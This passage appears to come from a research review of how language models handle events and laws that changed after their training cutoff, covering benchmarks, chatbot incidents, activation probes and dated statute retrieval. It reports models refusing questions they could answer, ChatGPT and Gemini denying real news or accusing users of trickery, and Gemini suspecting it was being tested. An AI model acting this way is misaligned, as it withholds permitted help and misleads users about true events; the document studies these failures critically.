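With p at 0.079, guessing would raise PLLuM's score only if c, the penalty for a wrong answer, were below about 0.086, or roughly a twelfth of the credit for a right one.

Models can also refuse questions they could answer. GPT-4o refused 99% of LLMLagBench's questions about events after October 2023, but in the example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, it correctly dated the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2023 once the system prompt changed its stated cutoff. Some of the refusals may therefore reflect a habit of declining any question about events after a certain date, which is why Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately from scores.

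Models can also refuse questions that they could partly answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* asked post-trained models questions such as "What city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics?" The models refused 54% of the prompts and made up an answer to 5%. Any model trained on a large amount of web text could name the host of the latest Games covered in its training data and add the year.

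### False assertions in EHQ-3000

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) measured what newer models do when they lack an answer. Their test, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions of each of four kinds: events after the cutoff, invented people and things, true but very obscure facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. The questions about events are split equally among politics, science and technology, sport, world events and economics.

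The researchers recorded when each claim became true separately from when its source appeared, because an article from 2026 may describe a much older event. They used a question for a given model only if the claim became true after that model's cutoff. This rule excluded no questions, because every event came after the latest cutoff of any model tested. DeepSeek-V4 has no published cutoff, so the researchers assumed that its data end no later than 31 January 2026.

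All the models therefore faced the same questions, but the time between cutoff and events varied. The events came more than two years after GPT-4o's cutoff and perhaps only months after a newer model's. Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't separate the effect of any improvement in training from the effect of this difference in time.

The researchers collected answers from 14 models in early August 2026, with search and reasoning turned off. A rule-based program sorted them into refusals, hedged answers, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong ones. The share of unqualified wrong answers, or false assertions, ranged from 11% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65% for GPT-4o-mini. It was 16% for Claude Sonnet 5, 32% for DeepSeek-V4 and 63% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates cover all four kinds of question, so they are only a rough guide to how models handle recent events. On the event questions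 alone, the models gave an unqualified correct answer 4.8% of the time, which could be luck.

For six models that took both this test and LLMLagBench, the results often differ greatly:

| Model | Refused, LLMLagBench, after last drop | Refused or hedged, EHQ-3000 | False assertions, EHQ-3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 97% | 86% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| Nova Pro | 91% | 44% | 49% |
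| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 28% | 65% |

These models look almost equally cautious on LLMLagBench, but GPT-4o-mini makes five times as many false assertions as Claude Sonnet 4 on EHQ-3000. LLMLagBench openly invites models to answer "I don't know", which plausibly explains its high refusal rates, but the two tests also differ in their questions and scoring.

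Scoring errors explain some of the difference. Two people labelled a sample of 560 responses, and they agreed closely with each other but often disagreed with the program. Compared with the final human labels, the program underestimated the share of refusals and hedged answers by about 14 points on average, and overestimated the share of false assertions by about 15 points. These errors are too small to fully explain the gaps between the two tests, which are 47 to 68 points for the last four models in the table.

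The program's error was also smaller for the Claude models than for the rest, so their lead looks larger than it is. The four Claude models still had the highest overall scores with the human labels, though in a different order, and those labels covered only 40 responses per model.

A newer model isn't always more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 made slightly more false assertions than Claude Sonnet 4 (16% against 13%). It still ranked first overall, mainly because its stated confidence matched its accuracy better. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On the questions Claude Sonnet 5 answered without hedging, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 14 points. For Gemma 4 31B the difference was 74 points, so its stated confidence would be little help in deciding which answers to check.

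Events close to the cutoff may need separate treatment, because the training data often contain a few early reports of them. Şenol and colleagues cite *Knowledge of Knowledge*, a 2023 paper by Amayuelas and colleagues, as showing that models fail to hedge on events near their cutoff. That result is for models from 2023 or earlier, and EHQ-3000 can't show whether it still holds, because all its events come after the latest cutoff and its scores don't separate events soon after a model's cutoff from later ones.

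### When a model denies a real event

On the day of the attack on Venezuela, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro had not been captured. It attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation or a hypothetical scenario. Marcus quotes Barrett's account in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* and writes that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

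Perplexity's reply denied the invasion and also gave an extrapolated answer, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) calls the reply technically accurate because of that date. But the date applied only to Maduro's presidency. Perplexity's false statement that there had been no invasion was undated.

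The ChatGPT version had a cutoff of September 2024, so its parameters couldn't contain information about the attack. The cutoff explains why it lacked the answer, but not why it denied the event. Marcus argues that language models on their own can't keep up with new events, whereas CJR blames the system that decides when to search. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. They reason that OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in those two days.

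Their retest results could have other explanations. Marcus got correct answers within a couple of hours and guesses that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. There was also far more coverage to find by 5 January, and a model may search on one attempt and not on the next. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing power on the answer. If so, the event was surprising enough to trigger a check meant to catch bad questions, and the check made the answer worse.

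CJR points out that such a reply does more harm than an ordinary error, because it may convince users that someone has manipulated them. A user who gets a refusal will probably look elsewhere, but one who reads that the news is misinformation may stop believing an accurate report.

A model can also dispute the date. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had tried it the day before. According to his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and pictures from that year, it replied that they were AI-generated and pointed to details in the images as proof. It dismissed real Wikipedia entries in the same way.

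Karpathy then noticed that he hadn't turned on the search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date and changed its answer to agree with him. He also thinks he may have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, in which case the model was repeating a wrong date it had been given. Most people who used the finished product would have had neither problem.

Even so, similar behaviour continued after the release. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives examples from February 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro had both a search tool and the correct date. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but the summary of its reasoning described the search results as suspicious because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. It took these details for satire or an alternate reality. On a question about the leading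 language models, the reasoning treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as hypothetical. On another question, the model concluded that the search results were probably simulated and that someone was testing it.

Missing data can't fully explain the first example. On LLMLagBench's online leaderboard, which covers newer models than the paper does, Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge drops off in December 2024, a month after Trump and Vance won the election. Its training data therefore probably included the result. But the data may have contained so much more text from before the election that the model still treated a second Trump term as unlikely, much as models can name an earlier office holder even when they have learned the newer one.

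The answers in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* were nearly always reasonable, so a user who didn't read the model's reasoning wouldn't have noticed anything odd. The main drawback was the time and text the model used to work out whether the present was real. All these cases are individual conversations that people reported because they were striking, so they show that models sometimes deny real events but not how often.

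### Accepting false claims and rejecting true ones

A developer could prevent denials of real events by training a model to accept whatever users report, but anyone could then mislead it with an invented event. A model that rejects every unfamiliar event is hard to fool this way, but it will deny true news. If 90% of the recent events that users mention are real, the model that accepts everything gets 10% of them wrong, and the one that rejects everything gets 90% wrong. If most of the events are hoaxes, the second model does better.

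Bayes' rule shows what a model would need to know to do better than either. The odds that a reported event happened are

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if the event happened ÷ chance of this report if it didn't).

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that a particular president had been captured were 1 to 999 before anyone reported it. If users are 10,000 times as likely to ask about a capture that happened as about one that didn't, a question about it raises the odds to about 10 to 1, or 91%. If hoaxes about such captures are popular and the ratio is only 100, the odds rise to about 1 to 10, or 9%. A model that considers only how unlikely the event seemed beforehand will deny almost every major surprise. A model without search has no good way to tell which ratio applies, so it should leave the question open.

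Models can reject some false claims using general knowledge alone. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 800 AI-written false claims about eight events after its cutoff. The model judged each claim true, false or uncertain and chose one of four grounds for its verdict: specific facts it remembered, general knowledge, a resemblance to known conspiracy theories, or no reliable basis.

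The model chose "no reliable basis" for 55% to 63% of the claims about the Paris Olympics, the conflict between Iran and Israel, the collapse of the Baltimore bridge and Project 2025, a plan for a conservative US administration, but for only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the forum are older than the model's cutoff, and a model doesn't need news from 2024 to reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people. The model reported these grounds itself, and they may not match how it reached its verdicts. Still, the figures suggest that general knowledge is much more useful for rejecting new versions of old rumours than plausible inventions about new events.

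EHQ-3000 includes questions about invented people and organisations as well as real events after the cutoff, both of which are unfamiliar to a model without search. Scores on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.95 across the 14 models, so models that avoided treating inventions as real also tended to avoid false assertions about real events. The exact figure means little with so few models, four of them from one company, but the result fits the explanation that general caution about making claims produces good scores on both.

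That tendency isn't the same as good judgement, since a model that refused every question would get the best possible score for caution on EHQ-3000. For the blacked-out documents, Şenol and colleagues could rule out blanket refusal by putting the missing text back. In 96% of the pairs, models held back when the answer was missing and answered correctly when it was there. They had no equivalent control for recent events, which would be to ask similar questions about events from before the cutoff.

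*RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking test, found that models judged claims from 2025 much less accurately than claims from before 2024. Accuracy can drop this way because a model accepts false claims or because it rejects true ones, and the two errors need opposite corrections.

A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether Gemini's suspicion of news from after its cutoff is a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. These attacks often try to convince the model of something strange, so a model trained to resist them might also resist strange news that is true. This is only a guess, but developers could test it by measuring how often a model rejects true reports before and after such training.

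The mix of true and false claims affects accuracy in any test like this. The final set in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* has 240 false claims and 40 true ones, so a model that rejected every claim would be about 86% accurate while denying all 40 things that really happened.

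## Detecting outdated answers from a model's internal activations

A model's invented answers often come with uncertainty that software can measure and use to warn the user. Outdated answers are harder to catch this way, because the model learned them from text that was correct when people wrote it. Elbadry and colleagues claim that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, still reveal which facts have changed since training. Their detector scores very well, but a model can't contain news from after its training, so the detector must be detecting something other than the change itself.

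### Confidence in outdated answers

A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's next token,

H = −Σ p × ln p,

summed over all possible tokens, where p is the probability of each one. If the model gives one token 95% and another 5%, H is about 0.2. If it divides the probability equally among ten tokens, H is 2.3.

In the tests by Elbadry and colleagues, entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, and 2.93 for fabricated answers. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so entropy helps a little in detecting outdated answers, but their range overlaps with that of correct ones. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy let 55% of the outdated answers through. The entropy of 31% of the outdated answers was lower than that of the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected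 if both groups had the same distribution.

Another method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree in meaning. It detects when a model invents a new name each time, but not when the model names the same former coach every time. Such outdated answers can be very common in models without post-training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, the base OLMo2 models completed 81% of prompts about recurring events with a real but older answer and 4% with the current one.

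### A probe for changed facts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one layer. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that one group of questions scores high and the other low. Elbadry and colleagues trained probes to separate drifted questions, for which the correct holder took over after the model's cutoff, from the rest. The label depends only on when the holder changed, so it is the same whether the model's answer is outdated or fabricated.

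Results are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen drifted question scores higher than a randomly chosen undrifted one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two drifted questions score 3 and 1 and two undrifted ones score 2 and 0, the drifted question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

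The 3,511 questions the researchers had sorted by type of answer cover 1,342 facts in four relations, such as head coach. For every layer of each of the six models, they recorded the activations at the start of the answer, trained probes on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest. They reported the results from the best layer.

| Model | Cutoff used | AUROC, all years | AUROC, later years only | 95% interval, later years |
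|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.78–0.91 |

The year in the question inflated the first set of scores. A question about 2015 can't have drifted for any of these models, whereas many questions about 2026 have, so a probe that detected only the year would score well. The researchers therefore trained and tested new probes only on questions about years at least one year after the cutoff. The average AUROC fell by 0.07, and the best layer changed in five of the six models, moving from layer 10 to layer 33 in Gemma-2-9B.

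This restriction probably only reduces the problem, although the paper claims to have eliminated it. Llama-2's remaining questions cover several years, and more posts have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024. The three models with the latest cutoffs have the fewest years of questions left, and their scores fell the most, by 0.10 to 0.14. They also have fewer drifted questions to learn from, which could explain part of that fall.

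### Comparison with other detectors

Elbadry and colleagues also tested eleven methods that don't use drift labels, including token entropy, semantic entropy and probes trained to recognise false statements. Averaged over the six models, these methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57, compared with 0.89 for the drift probe. The researchers conclude that any method based on uncertainty or correctness is, "by construction", unable to detect drift.

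The mix of questions offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a detector recognised every wrong answer perfectly. It would flag nearly all answers to drifted questions, but also every ordinary error about an unchanged fact. If s is the share of unchanged facts that the model gets right, the detector ranks a pair correctly with probability s and ties otherwise. A tie counts as half, so

AUROC = s + (1 − s) / 2 = (1 + s) / 2.

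Llama-2 answered only 14% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly, so even a detector that perfectly identified its wrong answers would score 0.57 on this test and appear to have nearly failed. Across the six models, this score ranges from 0.54 to 0.62.

The paper describes most of the ordinary errors as used only for training, so the mix of answers in the test is unclear. But entropy was much lower for correct answers than for outdated and fabricated ones, so if the test had left those errors out, entropy should have scored well above its average of 0.53. The comparison therefore mostly shows that these methods can't distinguish outdated answers from ordinary errors, which they weren't designed to do.

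The researchers also argue that drift is separate from correctness and uncertainty inside the model. A probe's weights define a direction among the activations, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines between the drift probe and probes for correctness and uncertainty were at most 0.14 in absolute value, and the correlations between their scores were at most 0.20.

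When the researchers removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and trained a new drift probe, its AUROC differed from the original probe's by at most 0.001. Removing ten directions for either property changed the AUROC by at most about 0.01.

These tests are weaker than they look because each layer of these models produces about 2,300 to 4,100 activations per token. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so nearly perpendicular directions are common. Removing ten directions also leaves thousands of others in which a probe can find the same information.

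The result also depends on the method. When the researchers used simple differences between group averages, the cosine similarity between the drift and uncertainty directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.60. They attribute this overlap to features that affect both, such as how familiar the model is with the subject of the question.

### Outdated or fabricated

A second set of probes distinguished outdated answers from fabricated ones with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. As before, outdated answers are those that named someone who had left before the cutoff. Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 of these in the whole dataset, so its AUROC of 0.89 is very uncertain (0.76 to 0.98).

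Familiarity could explain much of this result. A model is more likely to recall a real former coach of Paris Saint-Germain than of NK Lokomotiva, a much less famous club, so a probe that detected famous clubs would do well. Elbadry and colleagues checked whether the drift probe simply detects former holders. The probe gave low scores to answers that named a former holder when the post had changed hands before the cutoff, and high scores when the post had changed hands again after the cutoff. This rules out that shortcut, but familiarity could still explain the result for the second set of probes.

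The paper also calculated how much each layer adds to the score of the model's chosen answer. The pattern across layers was similar for outdated and fabricated answers, with an average correlation of 0.94. The paper uses this similarity to explain its claim that confidence can't separate the two. But average entropy was clearly lower for outdated answers, so confidence does separate them to some extent.

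### What the probe might be reading

Llama-2's training data ends before Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania. The probe could still predict that the post had changed hands, based on how often such posts do or how long the last governor in that data had already served.

There is good evidence that a model's activations contain the first clue that an answer may be outdated, which is whether the fact can change. In *MuLan*, probes on six models separated facts that can change, such as a footballer's team, from facts that can't, such as a birthplace. The probes were right 74% to 89% of the time on kinds of facts they hadn't been trained on. A classifier given only the wording of the sentences reached 60% to 64%, and the fame of the subject didn't explain the difference.

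The evidence for the second clue is less direct. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six successive sets of questions about famous people under made-up names. A probe could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. Training the model again on an earlier set made that set appear the most recent in the model's activations, and training longer on a set also made it appear more recent.

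Activations can reflect when in training a model processed text about a subject, and how much of that text there was. But developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so text about office holders doesn't appear in the order they served. The amount of text is the more plausible clue, because a holder who took office shortly before the cutoff appears in much less text.

Elbadry and colleagues didn't include a classifier trained on the same drift labels using only the question text. If such a classifier also scored 0.89, the activations would add nothing.

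### The same questions for models with different cutoffs

To show that the probe detects what each model knows, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical questions about posts whose holders had changed between the two models' training cutoffs. Only the later model could have learned the new holder. In twelve pairs, the probability that the earlier model got the higher drift score was between 0.975 and 0.998. In the seven pairs for which the paper gives the figure, the later model's probe was the only one to signal drift on at most 0.2% of the questions. Because the questions are the same, the researchers conclude that only the models' internal states can explain the difference.

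But the probes also differ, because each model has its own, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. A handover in 2023 counts as drifted for Llama-2 but not for Gemma-2, so training pushes the two probes towards opposite answers on these questions.

Many of the questions were probably in the probes' training data. The largest comparison used 985 questions, but the fifth of the dataset held out from training contains only about 700. Unless the researchers trained new probes for this experiment, at least 280 of the questions were training examples, and a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise their labels. Memorisation could explain why the results are better than those on unseen facts.

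The results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B make this explanation more likely. The cutoffs used for these models are only three months apart, in September and December 2023, yet the probability was still 0.992 on 128 questions about handovers between those dates. LLMLagBench, the news test, detects the last drop in Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge in March 2023, so the model may have known little about changes that autumn. If so, a probe that read the models' knowledge should have given both similar scores on many of these questions, while a probe that had learned the labels would separate the two models almost perfectly.

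If memorised labels don't explain the result, the experiment rules out that the probe detects only how often a post gets a new holder, since that is the same for both models. The probe could still be detecting how recently the stored holder took office. Llama-2 learned about Tom Wolf, who had governed Pennsylvania since 2015, while a later model could learn about Shapiro, who started in 2023. A probe that had learned that long-serving holders have usually left by now would flag Wolf and not Shapiro, even though neither model contains information about events after its own cutoff.

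The evidence best fits the reading that the probe estimates the risk that a stored answer has expired. This would be useful, but it couldn't detect an unexpected change. Researchers could test this reading by comparing the probe's estimates for posts whose holders suddenly died or resigned after the cutoff with those for similar posts whose holders stayed. They could also train two probes on one model, using labels for two pretend cutoffs. If those probes disagreed as strongly as the probes for two real models, the labels would explain the result.

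### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe may find information that has no effect on the model's answer. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between outdated and correct answers about heads of government, then removed that direction from the models' activations or added it to them. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and fewer than 10% of answers from each of the other three models.

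Adding the direction at a strength equal to the average size of the activations had a larger effect. In five models, it lowered the outdated name's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, by 1.7 to 6.5. The drop in Llama-2 was 3.5, which makes the name about 33 times less likely relative to a name whose logit stays the same. The current holder's logit rose by 4.0 in Gemma-2-9B but by only 0.03 in Llama-2.

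The same change also lowered the logits of correct and fabricated answers, so the researchers think the direction represents competition between possible holders rather than outdated facts in particular. They don't report a comparison with random changes of the same size. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes can also alter answers, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the activations.

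*When Context Changes* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses, in tests where values change during a conversation. When the models answered with an old value, a probe still gave the current one an average probability of 85% in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model. The current value was in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that models can detect changes that happen after training.

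### Using a probe to decide when to search

A drift probe could save money by triggering a web search only when the model's stored answer is probably out of date. Elbadry and colleagues state in their discussion of related work that this gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but they don't report an experiment that supports the claim.

Suppose a system uses such a trigger on 1,000 questions, 100 of which concern changed facts. If the probe catches 80% of these but also flags 20% of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 allows, the system runs 260 searches (80 + 180) instead of 1,000. About 69% of those searches are unnecessary, and 20 questions about changed facts get no search.

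Probes may work less well on real questions, since the six models tested are small and the four relations all have clear handover dates. The paper is also a preprint, and no other team appears to have repeated its experiments. The closest comparison is the classifier that Hossain and colleagues trained on activations for a different task, finding conflicts between older and newer names. It did little better than chance. A probe also requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't normally give to users of commercial models.

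### Predicting which facts will change

A system can also estimate from the question alone whether the answer is likely to change. This method works with any model. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly real questions to a chat assistant. They had linguists label each answer as stable or changeable, then trained a small text classifier on part of the set.

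The classifier scored 0.91 on the remaining questions, measured by weighted F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 when the researchers asked them to judge the same questions. Random guessing would score 0.64. The models' uncertainty was a much weaker guide, correlating with the labels at only 0.17 to 0.35.

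An earlier classifier, trained on the Wikidata facts from *MuLan*, scored 0.34 on these questions, worse than guessing. The drift probe may have a similar weakness, because its training questions also came from Wikidata and covered even fewer relations.

A model's answer may still be correct even if the fact can change over time. Pletenev and colleagues tried adding their classifier's estimate to standard uncertainty measures to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct. For one measure, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on one question set, but for another measure it fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on a different set. Outdated answer keys may have contributed to these mixed results, since the paper lists several examples from those question sets.

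A search system also needs to know how quickly an answer is likely to change. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) trains a language model to predict a fact's duration by adding the word "lasting" to a sentence and having the model fill in a number and a unit. *HALO* (2025) instead estimates a half-life for facts in a database from the intervals between past updates. Under ordinary exponential decay, a fact with half-life h has a validity of

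0.5^(t/h)

after time t. With a half-life of two years, validity is 0.71 after one year and 0.25 after four. *HALO* discards a fact when its validity falls below a set threshold.

The estimate has to suit the kind of fact. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives an example from a cancer patient's medical record, where a fact's freshness is exp(−age/τ) and τ is its shelf life. If every fact is given a shelf life of 90 days, a genetic test result from 160 days ago has a freshness of only 0.17 and ranks below old blood pressure readings, although the mutation is still there. With a shelf life of ten years, the test result's freshness is 0.96.

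These formulas need the date someone last confirmed the fact. A database can store that date, but a language model's answer doesn't come with one. The model's effective cutoff could substitute for it, but would be too recent for any post whose latest holder the model had not learned.

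## Laws and medical guidance that change after training

Statutes go out of date differently from the names of office holders, because the earlier version of an amended statute normally still governs what people did before the amendment took effect. The correct answer to a legal question therefore depends on when the conduct occurred as well as when someone asks. In the earlier notation, the answer is a*(φ, t), with t set to the date of the conduct rather than to today. Many textbooks, court decisions and law firms' web pages that explain a former rule also remain in circulation after the rule has changed.

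Medical guidance changes less neatly than law, as evidence builds up and organisations revise their advice at different times. A doctor treating a patient today needs the latest recommendation, but someone reviewing a treatment from 2015 needs the advice that applied then.

### A tenant's email before and after an amendment

In Germany, a tenant can object to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required a written objection with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough.

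*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) turns this amendment into a test question. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord rejects the objection because it isn't a signed letter. The objection is valid, but it would not be if both dates were a year earlier.

| What the model does | Email of 20 February 2024 | Email of 20 February 2025 |
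|---|---|---|
| Always applies the old rule | Invalid (correct) | Invalid (wrong) |
| Always applies the new rule | Valid (wrong) | Valid (correct) |
| Matches the rule to the date | Invalid (correct) | Valid (correct) |

Prior and colleagues call the error in the first row post-cutoff staleness when the amendment came after the model's cutoff. They call the error in the second row recency bias. Retraining a model on text from 2025 could fix the first error but cause the second.

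The cutoff is also a less sharp boundary for laws than for a surprise resignation, because legislatures publish most amendments before they take effect. A model with a December 2024 cutoff could have been trained on text about the new rule for tenants, but it would still have to infer that the rule didn't apply yet.

### How often the law changes

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the law as it stood in September 2026. Half of the decisions cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The share is 67% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

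Over a few years the change is much slower. The same team's earlier test used the 2024 text of the Civil and Commercial Code, and two years later 2.3% of the test's citations were out of date. That is a rate of about 0.012 a year, compared with 0.25 for the posts in the invented example near the start. If other civil codes change at a similar pace, most of what a model learned about them is still current a year or two after its cutoff, and questions about old cases are the more common problem. Tax and customs rules probably change faster.

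Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal tests from 19 jurisdictions. Nine record which version of a statute the answer relies on. One of the tests, by Prior and colleagues, scores whether a model applied the right version, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues say that none does.

### Testing models on German statutes

Prior and colleagues took their questions from six federal statutes: the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act, the Building Code and the Commercial Code. Gemini 3 Pro compared successive versions of a provision and wrote a case whose outcome depends on which version applies. A lawyer and two senior law students kept 312 of the 697 questions.

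Of these questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, later than the training cutoffs of the two models tested on them. Another 113 require an earlier version of a single provision. One of those is whether a police officer could order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The answer is no, because the law has allowed this only since 24 August 2017. The remaining 84 questions combine several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version.

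The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome on the first two groups. In the last two columns, the models received statute text from the date of the case.

| Model | Rule needed | From memory | Web search | Dated text, found by similarity | Dated text, chosen from contents list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than cutoff | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than cutoff | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
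| ChatGPT-5.2 | Earlier version | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier version | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Earlier version | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

On the questions with several provisions, the last three models scored 26% to 43% from memory and 39% to 79% with dated text.

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% overstates its knowledge. None of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning, and only 14% earned full marks for applying the right version of the law. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap to the many yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. They also conclude that the models mostly applied superseded rules with confidence. But the reviewers had rejected questions whose outcome was the same under both versions, so a model that always applied the old rule should have got nearly every yes-or-no question wrong. A score of 40% suggests a mixture of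 old rules, guesses and perhaps some amendments that its training data had covered in advance.

The models were instructed to use only the legal texts provided and to decline with a fixed sentence when the information was insufficient. This complicates the results from memory, because the models had no texts in that condition and one that followed the instructions strictly would have declined every question. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times out of 115, which accounts for part of its lower score.

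Models can also get legal questions wrong when their knowledge is up to date, because the reasoning can be hard. VLegal-Bench, a 2025 test of Vietnamese legal reasoning by Dong and colleagues, covers multi-step inference, numeric thresholds and chains of exceptions, according to *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026). Prior and colleagues did not include control questions about unchanged provisions, and ChatGPT-5.2 got only half the outcomes right under older rules that were in force before its cutoff. Outdated knowledge therefore explains an unknown part of the poor results on new amendments.

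The evidence for recency bias is weaker still. A model that gets an old rule wrong may be biased toward the new one or may have learned neither. Prior and colleagues compared cases from before and after October 2014 and found a significant difference only with web search, where scores on the newer cases were 0.20 to 0.24 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They call their evidence on this point mixed.

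In the paper's remedy, a program extracts the date from the question and discards every version of the law that was not in force on that day. The model names the relevant statute, and the system then finds provisions in it, either by comparing their text with the question or by letting the model choose from the table of contents. The two search methods did about equally well. Without the date filter, accuracy dropped substantially on a subset of questions, but the paper gives no figure. The remedy also depends on the model naming the right statute and on the question stating a date, which every question in this test did.

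### The same case with the old and the new text

The German results don't separate the benefit of giving a model the right version of a law from the benefit of giving it any version to read. Akarajaradwong and colleagues separate the two by changing only the version. In one of their cases, Thailand's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a woman couldn't claim a lump sum from her dead sister's social security, because the law didn't list siblings as eligible heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings, so a model that reads the current text will award her the money.

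Thirteen open models answered questions on 1,670 such cases, and their answers were graded from 0 to 10 on the scale of the Thai bar examination. The models averaged 2.0 from memory, 3.2 when given the current text of the provisions the court had relied on, and 3.5 when given the text in force on the day of the ruling. Most of the gain came from having the relevant provisions in either version, which also meant the models didn't have to identify them.

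Where the law had changed, the right version still helped, adding 0.25 points for amended provisions and 0.79 for repealed ones. It added only 0.01 for unchanged provisions, which serve as controls. The gain for amended provisions came entirely from the 428 cases in which the rule itself had changed, where it averaged 0.45. In another 331 cases only the wording had changed, such as "the man and the woman" becoming "each spouse", and the old text did not help. The figure for repealed provisions measures something slightly different, because they have no current text and the models had less to read.

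One weakness is that Akarajaradwong and colleagues use the date of the ruling, whereas Prior and colleagues use the date of the events. If an amendment took effect between the two dates, the version of the law in force on the day of the ruling may not be the one the court applied.

Choosing the right version of a rule is harder when several are available. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. One notice may change a duty rate starting on a stated date, and a later one may change it back. The table shows the average percentage of strictly correct answers from nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

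| Task | From memory | With the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Give a value set by one named document | 36 | 83 |
| Give the value in force on a stated date | 38 | 63 |
| Give the value in force after an interval, such as "three years later" | 8 | 50 |
| Give the right value when the prompt states a wrong version | 4 | 21 |

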